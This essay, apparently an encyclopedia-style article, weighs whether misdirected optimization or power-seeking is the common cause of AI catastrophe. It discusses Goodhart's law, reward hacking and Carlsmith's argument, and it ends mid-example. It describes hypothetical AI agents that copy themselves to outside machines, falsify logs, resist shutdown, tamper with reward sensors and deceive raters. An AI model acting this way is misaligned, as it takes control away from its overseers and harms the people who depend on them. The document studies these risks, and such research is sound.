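# Misdirected optimization as a common cause of AI catastrophe

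## Proxies, optimization pressure and the three kinds of catastrophe

Misdirected optimization is the strong optimization of a target that differs from what people value. Some AI safety researchers regard it as the common cause of the worst outcomes they fear. In their view, an AI system very effectively pursues a target that only approximates what its designers intended, and the difference between the two causes the damage. A rival account holds that capable systems tend to gain and keep control, and that this power-seeking is the main cause of the damage. Other researchers doubt that real AI systems behave as either account supposes. The disagreement matters in practice because people who blame the target will take different precautions from people who blame power-seeking.

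### True objectives, proxies and the best of n

The true objective is whatever a system's designers, or the people it affects, actually value, whether or not anyone can write it down. A proxy is a stand-in for it that somebody can measure or specify. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller to give a feverish child. The true objective is an answer the parent can safely act on. Checking every answer would take an expert's time, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers, and use its score as the proxy. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes this arrangement and cautions that the human choices are themselves an imperfect measure of what people care about. A rater may well pick the fluent answer over the correct one. If the rater never checks whether the dose suits the child's weight, the match between dose and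 weight becomes an unmentioned feature, which is something the true objective depends on but the proxy leaves out.

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects for high proxy scores. The simplest such process is to choose the best of n candidates. The chatbot drafts n answers, the reward model scores them, and the parent sees only the one with the highest score. There is no pressure when n = 1, but when n = 10,000 the winning answer has a score that the chatbot's answers very rarely reach.

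OpenAI measures this pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures, in units called nats, how much the answers after selection differ from those the model would have given without it. Keeping only the top hundredth of answers applies −ln(1/100), or about 4.6 nats. Choosing the best of n drafts applies exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which grows slowly with n, so reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 drafts. Developers who want more pressure use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely. In OpenAI's early experiments on summarization and other tasks, reinforcement learning could reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

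Even when a proxy differs from the true objective only by random error, selecting for high proxy scores also selects for error. Suppose a reward model's score for a draft is the draft's quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of any high score then comes from quality and half from error.

| Drafts searched | Pressure (nats) | Winner's average proxy score | Winner's average true quality |
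|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

As selection pressure increases, the proxy overstates the winner's quality by more and more, but the winner keeps improving. Optimizing an imperfect proxy therefore does not always cause harm, even under heavy pressure. Overoptimization is a stronger condition, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define as the regime in which a rising proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. Their results also suggest that the best-of-n model applies to trained reward models. They trained small reward models on the judgements of a much larger one, which served as the true objective, and found that the gains from optimizing against the small models behaved much like the gains from picking among random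 draws with noisy information about which is best.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it. In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit, which Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes as troublesome to operate. Central banks elsewhere were adopting monetary targets in the same years. Each tended to choose the measure of the money stock that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation, and hoped to control income and inflation by controlling that measure. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down.

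The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 could explain some of this. But according to *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for exactly the measures the banks had chosen as targets. A central-banking blog reposted this first-person account without naming its author, though it reads as Goodhart's own. The account repeats a remark attributed to Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

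Goodhart made this point at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies his conference paper, published in 1976, as the first to refer to Goodhart's law. The original version was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant it as a joke based on some limited observation. Decades later, Radix UK's *Big data* quoted him as saying that he was better known for that throwaway line than for his academic articles.

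The wording now best known comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the spread of auditing through British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the examination grade. The more everyone expects students to reach a given class of degree, the less that class reveals about any one of them. She took the idea from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had written nearly the same sentence a year earlier.

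Goodhart had in mind a relationship between economic quantities that shifts because people respond to a policy, but Strathern's sentence extends the law to any measure in any institution. *Goodhart's law* also describes a second way targets can fail, which matters for slow catastrophes. Authorities that have set a target want to show that they met it, so when they notice that the people they regulate are manipulating the figure, they have a reason to overlook it.

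### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law is often stated so loosely that it could apply to almost any disappointing result. Manheim and Garrabrant tried to make it more precise in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four mechanisms that often occur together.

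The table above shows the regressional variant. Selecting for a high score on any inexact measure, however good, selects for both quality and lucky error, so the winner's score overstates its quality.

In the extremal variant, selection pushes into a region where the relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Wind speed rises with height near the ground, so height is a fair proxy for wind, and someone looking for wind could keep choosing higher spots. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the relationship changes and the rule misleads. In this case, conditions really are different in the new region. In other cases, the original rule was too simple, such as a straight line fitted to part of a curve, and the simplification did no harm until selection moved beyond that part.

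The causal variant arises when acting on a relationship changes it. For example, a planner might use an accurate map of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and fill the best valley with them. The windmills slow the wind, which makes the map wrong even if the planner fully understood the valley before construction.

In the adversarial variant, other people or agents make the proxy fail. In the standard example, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some residents bred cobras to collect it, which left more snakes than before. Manheim and Garrabrant also include in this category the psychologist Donald Campbell's law, formulated at about the same time as Goodhart's, that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. An agent can also spoil a measure without a bounty,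 because it has its own aims and knows how others will use the measure. An AI system that behaved well in safety tests only because developers release the systems that pass would be an adversary of this sort. Here the proxy and power-seeking accounts begin to describe the same events.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful and that regressional effects do not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is persuasive here because if ordinary measurement error counts as a Goodhart effect, then Goodhart effects are everywhere, and pointing to one explains very little about a catastrophe.

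### Reward hacking, goal misgeneralization and power-seeking

Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization are two failures in AI training that look alike from outside. Reward hacking, which some papers call specification gaming, means scoring well on a proxy in a way the designers did not intend. In a much-cited case from 2016, an AI agent playing a racing video game got a high score without ever finishing the course. Goal misgeneralization means learning a goal that fits the training data but differs from the intended goal in new situations. For example, if designers train an agent to collect a coin that lies at the far right of every training level, the agent may learn to run to the right instead. It would then run past the coin if they moved it.

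The two failures differ in how the proxy would score the bad behaviour. The racing agent's laps got top scores, so the score was at fault. The coin collector would earn nothing for running past the coin, so its score was sound, but the training data left the goal ambiguous. Both cases fit the definition of misdirected optimization, but the coin collector's misdirected target was its learned goal rather than the score, so a better score would not have helped.

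Power-seeking means trying to gain or keep control over resources, people or one's own operation in ways the designers did not intend. An AI system that copied itself to an outside server to avoid replacement would be seeking power, whatever it planned to do afterwards.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, such as money, computing power and continued operation. It applies to most goals but not all, since an agent whose only goal was to shut down quickly would have little use for any of these. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith relies on this claim in his argument that advanced AI could lead to humans losing control.

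### Three kinds of catastrophe

Reckless side effects are harms that a system causes while pursuing a target, because the target gives no weight to what is harmed. Suppose a group of governments asks an AI system to cool the planet and judges its success by average global temperature. The system finds a cheap mixture of particles to spray into the upper atmosphere, and the temperature falls on schedule. But the spraying also weakens the monsoon, which the target doesn't account for, and harvests fail across South Asia.

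In slow proxy capture, measurable targets gradually steer institutions away from what people value, without any single disastrous event. For example, hospitals, schools and ministries might delegate more decisions each year to AI systems optimized for waiting times, test scores and approval ratings. All of these figures would improve, but after twenty years patients would be sicker and pupils would know less. The officials who might have noticed would be relying on the same figures, and few people would remember how to run the institutions without the systems.

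Takeover means that AI systems gain control that people cannot take back. A company might deploy thousands of AI agents to run its power plants and data centres as profitably as possible. A shutdown would end the profits, so the agents place copies of themselves on outside machines and falsify the logs that would reveal the copies. When the operators try to intervene, they can no longer cut the power.

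All three stories involve a proxy, and only the last involves an attempt to gain control. This seems to support misdirected optimization as the common cause, but only weakly, because nearly any story of failure can be told so that it includes a proxy.

### Four tests for a common cause

To show that the three kinds of catastrophe have a common cause, an account should first identify the same thing at work in each, under a definition fixed in advance. If "proxy" means a training score in one case, a government statistic in another and an AI system's private goal in the third, the three cases may have separate causes. Anyone who proposes power-seeking as the common cause must likewise show that the failed monsoon case involved a bid for control, or explain why that case does not count.

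An explanation of AI catastrophe as misdirected optimization must also distinguish catastrophe from harmless failure. The monetary targets of the 1970s failed, and central banks moved on to other methods. If the explanation fits that episode as well as it fits the loss of human control, it is missing whatever makes only the second catastrophic. The missing factor could be the amount of optimization pressure, the importance of the feature the proxy omits (on which there are formal results), or lock-in, meaning whatever makes a harmful state irreversible.

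The two accounts also make different predictions. Both expect very capable systems with the wrong goals to cause trouble, so such trouble favours neither account. Cases where only one factor is present can distinguish them. If misdirected optimization is the root cause, systems that never try to gain control should still be able to cause catastrophic harm, and harm should grow as pressure on a flawed proxy grows. If power-seeking is the root cause, systems with quite different goals should use the same means, and bad targets should stay correctable for as long as people keep control.

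The last test is whether the account points to a remedy. People who blame the target will try to improve it or limit how hard any system optimizes it, while those who blame power-seeking will restrict what systems can reach, watch for attempts to gain more, and protect the ability to switch them off. Switching a system off would also help if its target were flawed, so the success of that remedy would not show which diagnosis was right. A remedy counts as evidence only where the two accounts make different predictions about whether it will work. They do so, for example, for a system that has a flawed target but no means of gaining control.

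## The case for misdirected optimization as the common cause

People who hold this view think an AI system could cause a catastrophe if its target leaves out something important and it is capable enough to pursue that target a long way. The system would not need to be hostile or want control.

### The fragility of value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. His main example is boredom, which keeps people from wanting to repeat one experience forever, however good it is. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values except this one, and that replays a single perfected experience until the end of time. A second imagined mind wants the feelings people enjoy but does not care what causes them, so it constantly feels that it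 has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. In both cases one omission removes nearly all the value. Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would do this, but not that every omission would.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not dislike repetition. A mind must try new things to learn, but learning requires only a limited amount of exploration, so most possible optimizers would explore for as long as it helped and then keep using the best option they had found. He attributes the human taste for novelty for its own sake to our particular evolution, and says other minds would have no reason to share it. He concedes that he is stating a conclusion rather than proving it, and says the full defence draws on about 75% of his posts on Overcoming Bias.

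If Yudkowsky is right, the size of an error in a target doesn't reliably predict the harm it will do, which helps explain how a slightly wrong target could be catastrophic. But in his examples, a single set of goals already governs the whole future. If a mind that never got bored ran only a concert hall, it would put on the same concert every night and the audience would go elsewhere. The fragility of value describes what people lose once an optimizer has nearly unlimited influence, but it doesn't explain how the optimizer gained that influence.

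### Goodhart's curse

When a system searches for high proxy scores, it also searches for errors in the proxy. Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for this effect. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes it as a combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. A nearly right target might still be safe if the system never reached its errors, but the curse is a reason to expect the system to reach them.

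The optimizer's curse is essentially the regressional effect, which did not stop the best of n drafts from improving. But Arbital gives an example in which selection does harm, because the worst actions also have the least reliable estimates. Five actions are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others would each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will choose one of the bad ones about nine times in ten. On average, its choice will look worth about $100 but lose about $17, while a random choice would lose only $5.

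An AI system could have the same problem if its target matches human values closely in familiar situations but poorly elsewhere. Many of the highest-scoring options would be ones where the target and human values differ, so the system could choose them without looking for mismatches. A more capable system considers more options, so it would find mismatches that a weaker one had missed. Good behaviour from the weaker system would therefore be limited evidence that its successor would behave well.

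One natural remedy is to make the system uncertain about its goal, so that it treats human reactions as evidence of what people want. Arbital describes how this could fail. Suppose developers define human values in terms of human brains. While the system has little information about brains, it remains uncertain and takes it into account when people say that killing the housecat is bad. Later it scans a brain in full detail and concludes that the best outcome under its definition is to feed people heroin. It is no longer uncertain, so it stops treating shouts of "stop" as evidence. The definition was wrong from the start, but the error was hidden while the system had little information about brains.

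Another remedy is mild optimization, in which the system is designed to stop short of the highest score it could find. *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, an online discussion of the problem, includes the objection that mildness reduces the bias towards errors but doesn't remove it. On this view, developers would also need a guarantee that the system's departure from human values stays within some fixed limit, however hard the system optimizes.

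These arguments would be stronger if their proponents could say exactly when the curse applies. Arbital says that nobody has yet done this convincingly. It also includes a counterexample from Scott Garrabrant, which is essentially the bell-curve case where the best of n drafts kept improving. The article offers one hint about the bad cases. A system that maximized smiles might fill the world with microscopic smiley faces and no happiness. A system that maximized happiness would also produce more smiles than usual, though far fewer than the maximum. So the best outcome for the true objective scores fairly well on the proxy, but the best outcome for the proxy is worthless. Proponents who invoke the curse have to argue that AI targets are more like the smile case than the bell-curve case.

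### Russell's missing variables

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, gives a reason to expect bad outcomes whenever a target leaves something out. When a system optimizes a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, he writes, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compares this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

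Optimizing an objective also changes variables the objective leaves out, because they are connected to the ones it includes. Suppose an AI system manages a farm's irrigation to maximize the wheat harvest, and the farm draws its water from a river that also supplies a town. If each extra litre adds even one grain to the harvest, the system will keep taking water until the river is dry, because its objective gives no weight to the town's loss, however large.

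Russell is right to say "often," because if the wheat can use only half the river, the system gains nothing by taking the other half. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell, calls his claim likely when maximizing the k variables takes them to values that would not occur naturally, but less clear when the variables need only reach plausible values. A system that had to produce only an ordinary harvest might leave the river much as it was. But even a modest target can cause trouble if the system tries to make success as certain as possible. To guarantee an ordinary harvest in every future drought, it might dam the river and keep all the water.

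### One cause for three catastrophes

From here, proponents can derive each kind of catastrophe in a single step. They explain reckless side effects by applying Russell's argument to the physical world. When a system cools the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere, its objective includes temperature but leaves out other variables, such as rainfall over South Asia.

Slow proxy capture extends the problem from one machine to many institutions. A hospital can improve its reported waiting times by treating patients faster or by changing who counts as waiting. Whenever the second method is easier, strong optimization will tend to select it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's story of a society that gets what it measures describes where this could lead.

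The same argument explains takeover if human control is one of the variables a system can change. People's ability to switch a system off or change its goals limits the score it can reach. If the target gives that ability no weight, a system that disables its off switch is treating human control as the irrigation system treated the river. Proponents therefore see no need for a separate explanation of power-seeking. Money, computing power and freedom from interference all help a system reach a high score, and a system that is good enough at finding ways to raise its score will find these.

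This account is simple, but its last derivation requires more of the system than the others do. An irrigation system can drain a river with the pumps it already controls, but to escape its operators, it would have to anticipate their actions and take steps to prevent them. Picking the best of n drafts involves no such planning, so takeover seems to require an agent, a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions. A developer who built only question-answering tools might then hope to avoid the problem.

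### Danger without an agent

Veedrac, an online writer on AI, argues against that hope in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). The essay tells the story of a language model that seems safe in every respect people usually worry about. It has no wants, no memory between runs and no sense of itself as a real object in the world, and it can think for the equivalent of only about ten seconds at a time. Its intuition is better than any human's, but its developers trained it only to predict text and give good answers.

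A user asks the model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that would prompt the model for ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and then run the code. The model doesn't need a hidden motive to give this answer, because it has learned that language models can write simple programs and that trying many ideas at once is an effective way to get something done.

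In the story the user does not run the program, but Veedrac describes what might have happened if they had. The program might have crashed, or placed a dozen unwanted orders. But one copy of the model might have noticed that the copies were poorly coordinated and written code to fix that. Later copies could have spread across the user's computers, recorded their results in a shared database and shut down the less efficient branches. The resulting system would have been an agent that single-mindedly pursued paperclips, even though the underlying model has no goals of its own.

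Veedrac concludes that agents do the damage but that the danger comes from "optimality", or being extremely good at general tasks. This differs slightly from Yudkowsky's position, which Veedrac understands to be that the danger lies in the search through possible futures. Veedrac's model does not search while it answers, but training has made it good enough to produce dangerous answers. If the user forbids the model to call itself, it can suggest calling another model. If the user asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the advice may lead to self-replicating machines that a single wrong instruction could turn against everyone.

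The essay's main analogy is to human history. Scientists pursuing other aims gained the knowledge that made engineered viruses and nuclear weapons possible. The discovery of DNA, for example, was not part of a terrorist plan to end the human race. The analogy supports the claim that general competence creates dangerous options. It gives less support to the claim that motives are secondary, because governments built nuclear weapons to gain power over one another.

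The story also depends on steps that Veedrac asserts without demonstrating, especially the step from a crude program to a coordinated swarm. One commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* complained that the essay presents an intuition as an argument. The commenter took it to imply that agency is independent of optimization power, and called that clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two. Veedrac partly concedes the point, predicting that every model that destroys humanity will do so by means of agents and accepting that avoiding that outcome is easier without an agent. The essay still supports the narrower claim that developers cannot make a highly capable system safe just by not giving it goals of its own. Someone still has to put the system's answers to use, but may not understand what those answers will do.

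### Deception without a plan to deceive

If agents can arise without a motive to become agents, systems might also deceive people without planning to. Researchers argued over this in 2022, after members of DeepMind's AI safety team reviewed published accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The team agreed that the most likely route was a system that seeks power in unintended ways because it has the wrong goals.

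A critic replied that the power-seeking story made more assumptions than it needed. Developers already train chatbots on human approval, and people sometimes approve of answers because the answers mislead them. Such training selects directly for deception, whether or not the system makes plans. In the critic's view, typical cases of reward hacking and goal misgeneralization lead most naturally to Christiano's world of misleading measures, and a story that reaches disaster with fewer assumptions deserves a higher probability. The critic did not call the power-seeking story implausible and expected advanced systems to become planners.

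One of the DeepMind researchers, speaking only for himself, answered that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens". He said a useful story adds details that cover most of the probability and suggest a solution, and he thought explicit deception did both. A system with bad goals that gave no thought to deceiving people would ask for their help with its plans, and they would stop it as long as they could still switch it off. He guessed that catastrophes from misaligned AI were about 20 times as likely to involve explicit deception as not. Explicit deception would also mean that the system knew its designers did not want what it was doing, so researchers could try to extract that knowledge.

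The critic doubted that the knowledge would take such a convenient form. People often deceive others by first deceiving themselves, or behave better when watched without deciding to. Training could give an AI system similar habits, and researchers who searched its internal workings for thoughts about deception might find none. The DeepMind researcher found this plausible but expected the system to compute a reason for preferring the deceptive action at some point, which a good enough analysis could detect. Neither side had experimental evidence to settle the matter, and the 20-to-1 ratio was a guess.

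Another participant asked why deception alone should threaten humanity, since a chatbot that misled everyone it spoke to would have no agenda beyond that. The critic answered that companies will let AI systems run more and more of the world because it is profitable. Among those systems, the ones that deceive people in ways that gain influence will tend to make more money, so companies will keep and copy them. Market selection could therefore replace the system's own plans in the DeepMind team's account. The participant accepted that reward hacking could be the only technical cause of a catastrophe, given the wrong social conditions.

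That qualification weakens the appeal to simplicity. The critic removed an assumption about what happens inside AI systems but added assumptions about society, including heavy dependence on AI and a failure to correct it in time, so the new account may not have fewer parts. It also still involves power, since the systems that survive are the ones that gain influence. The critic did show that power can accumulate without any system planning for it, which matters for anyone who hopes to prevent catastrophe by detecting scheming AI systems.

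### From training error to loss of control

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) give the most systematic version of the case. They try to connect the ordinary imperfections of machine learning to loss of human control in a single argument, and conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization.

Their first target is a belief they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, that training produces a model which fully satisfies its training objective. Standard learning theory divides the model's shortfall into three errors, none of which can be negative:

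total shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

A network that learns to recognize insects in photographs has approximation error because no network of its size can represent the ideal classifier. It has estimation error because it learns from a limited set of photographs, and optimization error because training ends before it finds the best network available. In practice all three errors are above zero, so the assumption fails.

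This conclusion is correct but weak, because it applies equally to a spam filter. Of the three errors, approximation and optimization errors leave the objective unchanged, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge. Estimation error is more worrying because limited data change what the network learns to aim at, which is how goal misgeneralization enters the chain. If most of the training insects sit on leaves, the network may learn to associate foliage with insects and fail when an insect appears against an unusual background.

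The next link is misspecification. Even a perfectly trained model would satisfy only the objective its developers wrote down, which is a proxy for the true one. Maier and colleagues doubt that anyone could write down the true objective. People disagree about what counts as ethical behaviour, and experiments show that even one person's preferences are often inconsistent.

Maier and colleagues use recent mathematical work on Goodhart's law to explain how an inexact proxy becomes a harmful one. The outcome depends largely on whether very large errors are more common than very large real improvements. If the improvements are more common, optimizing the proxy continues to help. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimization first stops helping and then does harm, which is called strong Goodhart. Maier and colleagues consider strong Goodhart a plausible default for general-purpose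 AI because the proxy leaves many directions unconstrained, and the gap between proxy and true objective can grow in any of them. They add that nobody can find the point at which the proxy fails in advance, since that would require a mathematical description of the true objective.

The argument depends heavily on this step, but the support for it is thin. The mathematical results cover particular families of probability distributions, and nobody has shown that the errors of general-purpose AI belong to the harmful ones. Being unable to rule out strong Goodhart is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that strong Goodhart normally happens.

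The final link is instrumental convergence. Maier and colleagues argue that as developers make systems more agentic, optimization will favour behaviour that keeps a system running and makes it hard to modify, because it earns higher scores. Human controls block some high-scoring actions, so optimization will also favour resisting those controls. Adding a rule against this would not be enough, because developers would have to define the forbidden behaviour precisely, which is another specification problem, and training would not guarantee that the system followed the rule. Once systems are better at resisting than people are at containing them, the loss of control becomes irreversible.

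Takeover does depend on this last link, power-seeking. Without it, the system would serve people worse as its score rises, but people who noticed could stop training it or switch it off. The paper's abstract warns of loss of control without mentioning this condition, but its list of contributions says the argument is "conditioned on instrumental convergence". The other two kinds of catastrophe can happen without power-seeking. A failed monsoon can kill millions before anyone can intervene, and institutions that have come to rely on misleading figures may never notice that they need to intervene.

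Proponents can argue that resistance belongs to the same cause because optimization produces it. That would explain the motive for resistance, but not whether resisting raises a system's score, which depends on what the system can do and what its operators can do to it, not on how wrong its target is. Money and computing power would be useful even to a system with a perfect target. But a perfect target would also give weight to people's wish to stay in control, so proponents can classify any unintended bid for power as misdirected optimization. This makes their account of takeover true by definition, so it is not evidence that flawed targets explain takeover better than power-seeking does.

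The distinction affects the remedy. Maier and colleagues want developers to limit optimization by stopping training early or restricting what a model can represent. But by their own argument, a heavily optimized system with a bad target would not escape human control if it had no effective way to resist its operators. Developers could therefore also keep control by restricting what their systems can access.

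## The case for power-seeking as the common cause

People who see power-seeking as the common cause of AI catastrophe accept that AI systems will often have flawed targets. They doubt that flawed targets alone would lead to catastrophe, because people can usually notice the damage and correct the target unless the system works to stop them. Carlsmith argues for this view in detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. The report concerns existential catastrophe, which he defines roughly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

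### Errors that resist correction

Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a problem with its objectives leads it to supply only one of them during certain storms. This failure could do serious harm. But the system doesn't hack into other computers to plan its deliveries better or resist when engineers try to take it off the grid. Carlsmith thinks it is much less dangerous than a system that did those things.

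Carlsmith gives two reasons for focusing on power-seeking. A system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't defend that power when people try to take it away. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to evade cleanup. A power-seeking system would try to evade correction, so its errors would persist and could grow. Carlsmith therefore compares it to an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory. Engineers made aircraft safe partly by learning from crashes, but that method works badly when people may be unable to undo an early mistake.

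The power-seeking account explains more easily than the misdirected-optimization account what separates catastrophe from ordinary failure. On this account, a power-seeking AI would try to stop people from correcting it, whereas nothing stopped central banks from dropping the monetary targets of the 1970s.

But correction takes time, even when nothing resists it, and a failed monsoon could kill millions before anyone intervened. Such a disaster would not necessarily destroy humanity's long-term potential, so it might not count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith could be right about the worst outcomes even if power-seeking plays no part in reckless side effects. Whether slow proxy capture could become permanent without power-seeking is a separate dispute.

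### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument applies to AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They make and carry out plans. They also understand the world well enough to work out what they could do with power over people. A program that plays only Go may plan well, but it lacks this understanding.

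Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if the designers did not intend it and it results from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading system that loses money because it misjudges a share price is incompetent rather than misaligned. Power-seeking, meaning an active effort to gain or keep power, is misaligned when it meets both conditions. He uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives.

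In 2021 he gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier premises were true. The last column multiplies these probabilities together.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
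| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith supports the second premise mainly by arguing that planning and an understanding of the world are useful for much of the work people want done. He gives a 20% chance that companies will do this work without them, for example by combining many specialized systems.

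Proxies matter to the third premise because a system may earn high ratings by hiding what it does. Developers also choose systems by how they perform, often without understanding how they work inside. Carlsmith still gives this premise only a 40% probability, partly because a system has to be safe only in the situations it will actually meet. He also expects testing to catch many problems. Tests would be less reliable if a system could recognize them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which adapts his argument, lists as one of its preconditions that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

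The fourth premise involves a trillion dollars of damage, about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina caused. Carlsmith expects smaller incidents to come first, but he doubts that every developer would heed them. He gives the fifth premise a probability of only 40% because damage on that scale would still be far from ending human control, and people might yet contain the problem.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. He had always described it as unstable, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reported in the Alignment Newsletter that his own numbers had given 3%, or about 4% after he reconsidered the fourth premise. Their agreement is weak confirmation, because both men were multiplying personal guesses. DeepMind's reviewers also worried that multiplying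 the probabilities of several premises biases the result downwards, because few people will put any premise close to 100%.

Carlsmith gave no probability for catastrophes in which misaligned systems do not seek power, so these figures can't show that power-seeking is a more likely route to catastrophe than misdirected optimization without it.

### Causes and paths

*Threat Model Literature Review*, the 2022 DeepMind review that prompted the dispute over deception, classifies ten published accounts of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by their technical cause and by the path from that cause to disaster. The causes are reward hacking, goal misgeneralization or both. The paths are power-seeking by a misaligned system and harmful interaction among many systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop.

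| Path to catastrophe | Reward hacking | Both causes | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1 account | 5 accounts, including Carlsmith's | 2 accounts |
| Interaction of many systems | 2 accounts | Gap | Gap |

The single account in the top left cell, by Michael Cohen and colleagues, shows how the two parts fit together. Developers reward an agent for keeping a room at a certain temperature, which the agent can observe only through a sensor. By experimenting, the agent learns that its reward depends on the sensor's reading, not the room's actual temperature. It then tampers with the sensor. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent's efforts to control its reward would be catastrophic for people.

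In eight of the ten accounts, catastrophe comes about through power-seeking, but this is weak evidence for Carlsmith's side because the reviewers counted what researchers had written and did not estimate how likely each kind of catastrophe was. They chose popular accounts in which the main source of risk was technical, and they acknowledged that they had not analysed interactions among many systems in much depth. They marked the two empty cells with question marks as possible gaps in the literature, so the empty cells are not evidence that such catastrophes are unlikely.

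The classification of Christiano's story of a society that gets what it measures, one of the two accounts in the bottom row, also depended on a choice by the reviewers. His original post was ambiguous about power-seeking, but his later comments suggested he had imagined it as part of the story. The reviewers analysed a version without power-seeking because that version differed most from the other accounts.

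The review covers only misaligned AI, so it leaves out other sources of severe harm. Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025), also at DeepMind, list misuse, mistakes and structural risks alongside misalignment. An AI climate system that kills people because nobody foresaw what its instructions would lead to might belong under mistakes.

The table gives every account a cause and a path, so optimization failure and power-seeking appear as two stages of one story. In all ten accounts, training first gives a system the wrong goal or rewards the wrong behaviour, and in eight the system then seeks power. Carlsmith's definition has the same structure, because misaligned power-seeking must result from a problem with objectives. This structure matters more than the number of accounts that include each stage.

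The team's finding that the first stage occurs everywhere is not very informative, because the team defined that stage broadly, counting a failure as reward hacking if even one piece of training feedback was bad. Google DeepMind (2025) still listed reward hacking and goal misgeneralization as ways misalignment can arise. The two accounts differ on how reliably a flawed goal leads to power-seeking and how much harm it can do if it doesn't.

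### The theorem about keeping options open

Carlsmith connects flawed goals to power-seeking through a version of instrumental convergence. He argues that a capable planner with problematic objectives should be expected, by default, to seek power in unintended ways. He acknowledges that this prediction could be wrong, since training might produce planners that never consider gaining power. But he thinks it would be delicate work to train a system that understood the uses of power and consistently overlooked them.

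Carlsmith illustrates the point with an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps. The hiders even locked away ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could have used the ramps to get past their defences. Carlsmith acknowledges that the setting was simple and that nobody was trying to discourage this behaviour.

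Alexander Turner and colleagues looked for a more general result in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021). The philosopher Thorstad explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that they studied an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each with its own reward. The agent always follows a plan that earns the highest total reward, though it may give less weight to later rewards.

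Suppose a warehouse robot has finished its work and must choose between two doors. The first leads to a cupboard where it shuts down for good. The second leads to a corridor, from which it can go to the loading bay, the workshop or the office and stay there. The robot is rewarded only for where it ends up. The four places are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points in an unspecified order, so there are 24 possible assignments.

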